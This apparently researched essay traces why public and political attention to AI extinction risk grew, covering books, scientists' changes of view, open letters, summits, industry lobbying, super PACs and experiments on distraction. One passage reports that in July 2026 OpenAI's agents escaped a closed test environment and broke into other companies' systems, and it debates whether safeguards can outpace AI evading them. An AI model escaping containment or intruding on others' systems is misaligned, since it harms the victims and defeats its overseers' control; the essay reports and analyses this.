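So few people worked full time on AI safety before ChatGPT that a book could have made a large difference by persuading a few hundred readers. At a 2015 effective altruism conference, Bostrom, Soares, Russell and Musk spoke together on the main panel, and AI dominated the conversations. Several attendees later became influential in AI, including Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. But the evidence that books recruited researchers is mostly personal accounts, and many of those credit Yudkowsky's online writing, which came before *Superintelligence*.

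The effect of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on leaders is easier to document, because Musk, Gates and Altman named the book and some of them spent money soon afterwards. They also repeated its argument to far larger audiences than Bostrom had.

Book sales alone were too small to have changed public opinion much. One percentage point of American adults is about 2.7 million people. If a book sold a million copies in the United States, and every copy persuaded a different adult to name AI as a possible cause of extinction, the share who name it would rise by less than 0.4 points. That share rose by 17 points between December 2022 and the latest survey. This calculation excludes any indirect effect through reviews, interviews and podcasts, which reach many more people than books do.

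The timing also suggests that the books did not have a large effect before 2025. Awareness was still very low eight years after *Superintelligence*, then rose in the months after ChatGPT's release, when none of the best-known books came out. The rise since April 2024 is harder to interpret because *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in the same period as much more capable AI systems and the videos that campaigners paid for.

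Public interest probably also helped the books. Becker, Bender and Hanna, Hao, and Yudkowsky and Soares all published theirs between April and September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT created a large audience for books about AI.

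## The view that attention followed the technology and its scientists

Most people who work in AI safety have a simpler explanation, which is that attention grew because the technology advanced. For decades, the argument about superintelligence concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Then engineers built systems that could hold a conversation and write software, and some of the most respected scientists in the field changed their minds. On this view, the books, donors and slogans mainly prepared people for evidence that came later.

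In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, the AI professor David Krueger recounts twelve years of arguing with other researchers.

### A worried student in Montreal

In late 2012, as he was giving up on a career in music, Krueger watched an online course on deep learning by Geoffrey Hinton. In deep learning, a computer learns from examples by adjusting the connections between layers of simple artificial neurons. Hinton's team had just won the leading image-recognition contest by an unprecedented margin. Krueger was even more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but the network made up plausible new words. He had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and now he thought it might take a couple of decades.

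Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. He expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry about extinction, to look forward to machines replacing people, or never to have thought about it. Most never had. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

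Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid. Bengio said the worries came from people who "read too much science fiction", and he played them down on Canadian radio. When he sent the interview to his research group, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The email discussion had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Around the same time, Bengio argued in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

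Krueger has campaigned on this for years and may remember his opponents' arguments as weaker than they were. His story also complicates the explanation it supports, because in 2013 the same evidence was consistent with either alarm or a lack of it. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was alarmed, though both knew the technical results better than Krueger did and one of them had produced the result that alarmed him.

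### From Russell's warning to Puerto Rico

Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss than a student because he had co-written the most widely used AI textbook. He spoke about the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In the British newspaper version, which Nerlich quotes, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The article came out about three months before Bostrom's book, so the book did not start the public warnings.

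The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of January 2015 and circulated an open letter, which it published on 12 January. The first 150 or so signatories included Hawking, Musk and the founders of DeepMind. They called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and the letter referred to the risks only as "pitfalls". An attached twelve-page document raised the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the field. Oren Etzioni, who was in the second group, signed the letter. Krueger told his colleagues that the document lacked urgency, probably because it was meant to win wide support.

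The letter helped make safety research respectable, but most researchers were still not worried. Krueger remembers that around 2016, when he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would typically answer "That's cool" and describe a project on computer vision. Some deep-learning researchers dismissed Russell as an expert in methods that their own had overtaken. Krueger later told Canadian MPs that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

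### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, began to change this. When OpenAI created GPT-2 in 2019, it invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the implications. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls going on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and he thinks the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

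ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That May, Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had believed general AI was decades away and was now lowering that estimate. He has put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%.

In interviews that spring, Hinton gave two technical reasons:

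- **Learning.** A large language model had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but knew far more than any one person. Its method of learning might therefore be better than the brain's.
- **Sharing.** If a thousand copies of a model each study a different subject, they can combine what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that describe their connections. A thousand students would have to teach one another slowly, in words.

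Bengio's reason was also that human-level AI might arrive sooner than he had expected. He told the United States Senate in July 2023 that he and Hinton had once thought it would take between a few decades and a few centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades.

These explanations support the view that progress persuaded them, because neither man mentioned discovering a new philosophical argument. Hinton had already doubted in 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. The typical AI researcher reacted differently. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect that machines would outperform people much sooner, but their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

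### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Scientists also warned collectively. The four best-known statements since ChatGPT differ in what their signatories asked for and in whether they mentioned extinction.

| Date | Request | Signatories | Mentions extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months or longer | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | No |
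| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei | Yes |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | More than 50,000, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Yes, in the preamble |
| July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | No |

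The March 2023 letter asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy describes the signatories as experts, but anyone could sign online. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and neglected exploited workers and the concentration of power. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

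Krueger proposed the May statement and wanted a single sentence that would attract broad agreement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, what would cause it or what governments should do. More than 100 AI professors signed. Critics said that speculation about the future distracted from known harms, and Gebru pointed out that some of the people warning about AI had invested billions of dollars in it. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre that published the statement, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

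The statement seems to have made the subject more respectable among politicians. Earlier that spring, a reporter had asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. Krueger (2023) noted in *Facing AI extinction* that she could not suppress her laughter. When reporters asked her about the statement two months later, she answered that people had to reduce AI's risks before they could enjoy its benefits. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". AI had changed little in those two months, so the famous signatories and Hinton's departure from Google better explain the change of tone.

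The 2025 signatories went much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public clearly supported building it. The Future of Life Institute published the statement on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its supporters included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the May 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

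Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the call for a prohibition as too vague to turn into policy. The call did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and scientists remain far from one. Russell had anticipated such doubts by describing the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

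The institute also exaggerated its public support. In its poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people who want some regulation or have no opinion do not necessarily oppose a race.

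### From Bletchley to Delhi

Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also supported an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio later led. Less than eight months after a press secretary had laughed at the idea of losing control of AI, governments were discussing it as a subject for diplomacy.

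Later hosts gave the danger less attention. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 concentrated on investment and public benefit. Vice President Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, focused on economic development and wider access to AI.

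### The events of 2026 and the employees' letter

Several developments in 2026 made loss of control easier to picture. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the main dates:

- In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- In June, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide.
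- In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI's abilities might soon grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, OpenAI's Shantanu Jain, wrote that in four years AI had gone from understanding language to making breakthroughs in mathematics.

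The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. No company wants to slow down alone, because it could lose customers and influence to a less cautious rival. If every company reasons this way, they all keep racing, even if they would all prefer to slow down together. An agreement would help only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it.

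The letter represents senior staff better than the workforce. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not heard about the letter in time. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

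Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could make readers think of hacking when the signatories meant the end of humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". According to The AI Daily Brief, others accused the signatories of wanting rules that would protect their own companies, or of being naive about China. They also asked why an industry needed Washington's help to stop work it could stop by itself.

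Other technology leaders were campaigning for the opposite. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay the same day arguing that everyone should have a "personal superintelligence". He said this would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

### The case against alarm

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he has never accepted their warnings. People who want to follow the most distinguished scientists still have to choose between them.

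LeCun believes that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In April he told an audience that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that understand the physical world and predict the results of their actions. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he pointed out that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. Good's failed forecasts are an example.

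LeCun also expects progress to be gradual enough for engineers to fix problems as they appear. He said in Seoul in October that, with proper safety standards, AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft. Engineers made aircraft safer after people were already flying, by investigating crashes and improving the next aircraft. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, reports in Korean that LeCun ruled out the sudden appearance of an AI with superhuman powers.

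Yann LeCun blames the July break-ins on careless companies and thinks better security would have prevented them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed".

The argument about language models has weakened. When LeCun said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces human knowledge, he himself made an exception for mathematics and software. The software exception matters because AI that writes software well can speed up the development of more AI. The comparison with aircraft is stronger, but it assumes that people survive each failure and stay in control long enough to learn from it. That assumption is reasonable if dangerous abilities arrive slowly, but much less so if they arrive quickly.

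LeCun's explanation of the break-ins is compatible with Bostrom's argument, since Bostrom's paperclip machine also does exactly what someone asked. The disagreement between LeCun and the people he criticises is over whether engineers can keep improving safeguards faster than AI improves at getting past them. The July incident doesn't prove either side right, because better safeguards might have contained those agents and still fail against a much more capable system.

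Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he objects that nobody has explained convincingly how it would kill every human, even if it tried. People live all over the world, and killing most of them is much easier than killing all of them. This is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of extinction. It is a weaker reason to doubt existential risk in general, because a machine could take permanent control and leave survivors.

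The psychologist Steven Pinker is another prominent sceptic. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says that he challenged Pinker to a debate and that Pinker replied with a public list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

### Does the timing fit?

The first wave of public warnings, in 2014 and 2015, does not fit well with the view that attention grew most when AI became more capable. AI systems could then recognise pictures and play simple video games, but they could not hold a useful conversation. A defender of the view can answer that progress was already fast and that people like Krueger could see where it was leading. But the best-known warnings came from physicists, a philosopher and entrepreneurs, while Hinton and Bengio, who understood the progress best, were still unconvinced. Technical progress gave the outsiders a reason to speak,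 but they mostly lacked the support of leading AI scientists.

The winter of 2022 fits much better. ChatGPT let millions of people test a capable AI system for themselves, and by April 2023 more Americans named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction. The rise came before Hinton left Google and the May statement was published, so neither can have caused it. About a year after both events, the share who named AI was only slightly higher, and the difference could be due to chance. The scientists' warnings apparently did more to change how politicians and journalists treated the subject than to make the public think of it.

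The next two years are harder to explain, because AI kept improving while the summits focused less on the danger and new warnings drew little attention. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company amid disputes over safety. Jan Leike, who also resigned, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post received 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post received only about a million views in two days, although AI was far more capable by then. A less senior researcher's resignation that September drew more than 100 million views within days.

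View counts are a crude measure, because they depend on who shares a post and whether the social network's software promotes it. But a hundredfold difference within seven months is too large for steady technical progress to explain. The disclosures of April, June and July fell between the two resignations, so perhaps people respond more to dramatic events than to gradual improvement. This version of the explanation fits both ChatGPT and the break-ins, but it is easy to fit to the facts afterwards, since almost any rise in attention to AI will have some striking event before it.

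Technical progress alone cannot explain the political pattern either. Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same advances since 2023, but only liberals have become much more concerned. The difference may come from how the two groups use AI or whom they hear about it from.

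## The view that the AI industry gains from talk of extinction

Some of the best-known people who warn about extinction also sell AI. Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies kept training more powerful models. Many critics think the public hears so many of these warnings because they are good for business.

The critics usually combine three claims:

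- Talk of extinction advertises AI, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful.
- It leads politicians to write rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot.
- It distracts people from the harm AI already does.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a warning might impress investors even if it never changed a law.

### Warnings as advertising

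*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Richard Seymour, Jacobin, 2026) treats the industry's warnings of extinction as a boast about how much its work matters and a bid for investment on an unprecedented scale. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) also argues that the warnings can double as marketing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds that the warnings help companies recruit by making the work sound important and prestigious.

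The argument is more convincing when applied to investors and recruits than to customers. An investor who hears that AI could take over the world may conclude that it could also do commercial work such as accounting. A hospital choosing software has no obvious reason to prefer a supplier that says nobody knows how to control its future products.

The dates rule out some people's stronger claim that chief executives invented the danger to promote AI. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, after others had already begun to worry about AI. In 2008 Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, was deciding how best to use her life and tried to contact Yudkowsky for a clearer account of why he worried about AI. The next year she spent a few months with the people in the San Francisco Bay Area who shared his worry, and argued with them because she was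 not yet convinced. About twenty of them were in the South Bay, though many more people commented on their blogs.

In 2013, effective altruists at a weekend gathering in Britain debated whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause, and the audience moved towards extinction risk. When Grace's team first asked AI researchers about the danger in 2016, OpenAI was less than a year old and had no product to sell. Grace belongs to the community this history describes, but anyone can check the main dates. Good and Bostrom had published their warnings before either event.

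Companies can still profit from a fear they did not invent, even if their founders sincerely share it. This may be true of OpenAI, since Musk and Altman had praised Bostrom's book before they co-founded the company.

The evidence that warnings increase sales or investment is mostly circumstantial. Warnings and investment both grew after 2022, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted interest and money, this sped up development, and faster development made more people worry. Marc Andreessen also doesn't fit easily with the idea that fear of extinction attracts investment. He is one of AI's most prominent investors, yet he rejects the warnings and spends millions opposing rules favored by people who believe them.

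### Rules that shut out rivals

In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Timnit Gebru says AI companies' requests for new rules are "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She wants courts and regulators to hold the companies liable under existing laws. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to get laws against free, open models because they would rather not compete with them.

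Regulation can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on this, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might therefore support the law even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

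Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers guard against catastrophes caused by their models, but it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which the start-up in the example could not have afforded. Such a threshold doesn't fully answer Ng's argument, because a developer who gives away a large model cannot control what people later do with it, and so may face more legal risk than a company that keeps its model private.

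OpenAI's position on regulation changed. In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate to require licenses for the most capable models, though he said the rules should not slow down small start-ups. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

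### The super PACs

Since 2025, people in the industry have funded both sides of the argument through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
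| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest contest | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without getting a supporter of lighter rules.

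Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, quote Hashim's earlier statement that the network aims to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". They write for Transformer, whose main funder also pays for AI safety work. But Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, similarly writes that the network wants to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

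QuitGPT also alleges in *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page against the network, that the network tried to discredit "doomers". It says the network ran a false Twitter account called "Jonathan Doomer" that called for political violence, so that people would blame activists. QuitGPT is openly partisan, and its page is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Attacks on the safety community by Sacks and industry-backed funds are better established, and they are hard to explain if the whole industry wants the public to fear extinction.

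The super PACs did not always campaign on AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Advertisements like these don't spread fear of AI or confidence in it.

Leading the Future's spending counts strongly against the capture claim as a description of the whole industry, because its donors are not asking for expensive rules that only they can meet. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that this side of the industry believes regulation entrenches the companies that already lead the market. Andreessen and Gebru therefore make a similar accusation against the companies that ask for rules, but Andreessen wants fewer laws, while Gebru wants officials to enforce existing ones.

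The capture claim is more plausible for Anthropic, which does want stronger rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Anthropic might gain from rules it already follows if its rivals had to change more. But it would have to obey them too, so its donations are consistent with either sincere worry or self-interest. One way to tell these apart would be to see whether the company supports rules that burden it more than its rivals.

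### The slowdown and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Altman, Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four largest laboratories had endorsed safety over growth, "even at a cost". Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Such a framework could set strict national rules, but it could also override state laws, as Leading the Future wants.

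Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported the case for the Associated Press. The subscribers' argument has three steps:

1. The companies are rivals, and competition makes each of them improve its product quickly.
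2. Their leaders agreed in public to progress more slowly than competition would otherwise make them. The complaint also cites the July letter from AI companies' employees as an early stage of the agreement.
3. Subscribers therefore get less for their money, and competition law forbids rivals to agree on that.

The subscribers object to a private agreement between companies, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or for an exemption from competition law. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

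These are allegations, and four people can agree in public without making a contract. Even if the subscribers are right about the law, they have not shown that the safety warnings were insincere. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, distrusts the companies but takes the danger seriously. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies decided how to keep it safe.

The slowdown also only partly fits the capture claim. The four leading companies might gain from an agreement, because they could save money on computing without losing ground to one another. But a voluntary slowdown would help Meta and the Chinese developers catch up, when capture is supposed to shut such rivals out, unless governments forced them to slow down too.

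### The distraction claim

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, thinks the companies benefit most when public attention is directed away from them. In November 2025, in a remark El Louadi quotes, she said that three or four companies were gathering unprecedented computing and economic power while public conversation was "diverted toward science-fiction scenarios". El Louadi says this could do damage by leading governments to spend time and money on machines that don't exist, letting the leading companies pose as the only credible experts on safety, and leading the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future catastrophe.

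The complaint became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* records that in June of that year Nature's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint returned when the chief executives called for a slowdown in 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in a left-wing outlet, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting the choice as one between an AI apocalypse and an AI paradise distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. But the same day in The Nation, which is also left-wing, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

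Whether warnings about extinction distract people is a question about cause and effect, and researchers can test part of it. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, worked as follows:

1. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, and nobody took part twice.
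2. They divided each sample into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms such as bias, or about its benefits. The fourth group read none.
3. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.
4. They asked people to rate whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

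The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much their ratings of immediate harms differed from those of people who read no headlines.

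| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, though only the first is statistically reliable. The fall of 0.42 in May deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall just missed the threshold, at 5.1%. A similar fall in June would have been real support for the distraction claim, but the larger June sample showed a small rise, so the fall in May was probably chance.

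In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. Hoes seems to have little sympathy for people who fear extinction. When she announced the results, she called their worry "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes and objects to. Her apparent view makes a result in their favor somewhat more believable.

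The experiments have two main limits. People read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while the public has heard warnings for years. More importantly, a person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a Senate committee cannot hold hearings on superintelligence and biased hiring software at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but not against the claim that it distracts regulators and funders. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

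### Legislators, funders and editors

Talk of extinction grew suddenly in the spring of 2023, but US policymakers still addressed AI's present harms later that year, which suggests that it had not taken over their attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

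The Bletchley summit gives the critics a better example. Three of its four round-table discussions of risk were about existential risk or related subjects, and only one was about matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Britain's House of Lords, however, called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

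Donors to AI ethics did not withdraw either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. AI safety still has far more money, but its main donors might not have given that money to AI ethics even without talk of extinction.

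A statistical comparison of Google searches over the same period found little sign that interest in existential risk reduced interest in AI ethics. Searches for several of the best-known advocates of AI ethics rose. The clearest exception was copyright, which drew slightly less interest when interest in existential risk was higher. The method could not rule out other causes, such as news stories that affected both kinds of search. The researcher who collected this evidence on policies, grants and searches called each part of it weak. That researcher works in AI governance, closer to the safety community than to AI ethics. The evidence ends in 2023, so it does not show what happened later.

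In 2026, the most intense month of warnings about future AI did not stop officials from acting on a present harm. Hashim and Irwin report that a month after the chief executives called for a slowdown, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children.

Research on news coverage suggests that the industry influences editors more through news of its own announcements and products than through talk of extinction. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, the director of the Reuters Institute, reviews this research. In a 2018 study of British coverage, nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from the industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 other studies found mostly positive coverage. Most of this research is older than ChatGPT,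 but later coverage gave extinction less space than most other risks. If journalists neglect harm to workers or minorities, product launches have probably taken up more of the space than warnings about superintelligence have.

### Which companies and which years

Commercial interest explains little of the first rise in public awareness, because the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction had already grown by April 2023, and most of the chief executives did not sign a warning about extinction until May. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to welcome the attention, since both needed investors and staff, and OpenAI was also asking for licences. Those months are the best case for the advertising and capture claims, though the companies would have said much the same things out of either self-interest or sincere fear.

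From August 2025 the industry was openly divided over regulation. OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against it, while Anthropic was funding one in favour. Meta had never fitted the claim of regulatory capture well, because its former chief AI scientist, LeCun, dismissed the danger and Zuckerberg promised everyone a personal superintelligence. In 2026 the claim remains most plausible for Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the rules it wants would hurt its rivals more than itself.

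Company leaders probably did more to spread the warnings in September 2026, when four rivals gave the same message within a day and news organisations around the country reported it. People who distrust those leaders may still believe them when they call their own product dangerous, because saying so seems to go against their interests. But the warnings do not seem to have helped the leaders win voters' support for AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the elections, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and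 AI super PACs had spent most of their money in competitive races backing candidates who lost.

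## The view that the political climate decides which warnings spread

Four days before the chief executives called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on Twitter. More senior people had left AI companies with similar warnings and drawn much smaller audiences. Senators from both parties responded to Coxon within about two days. One explanation is that the political climate had changed. By September 2026 many Americans were angry about AI for other reasons, so they were more willing to listen.

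### What Coxon wrote and how Anthropic replied

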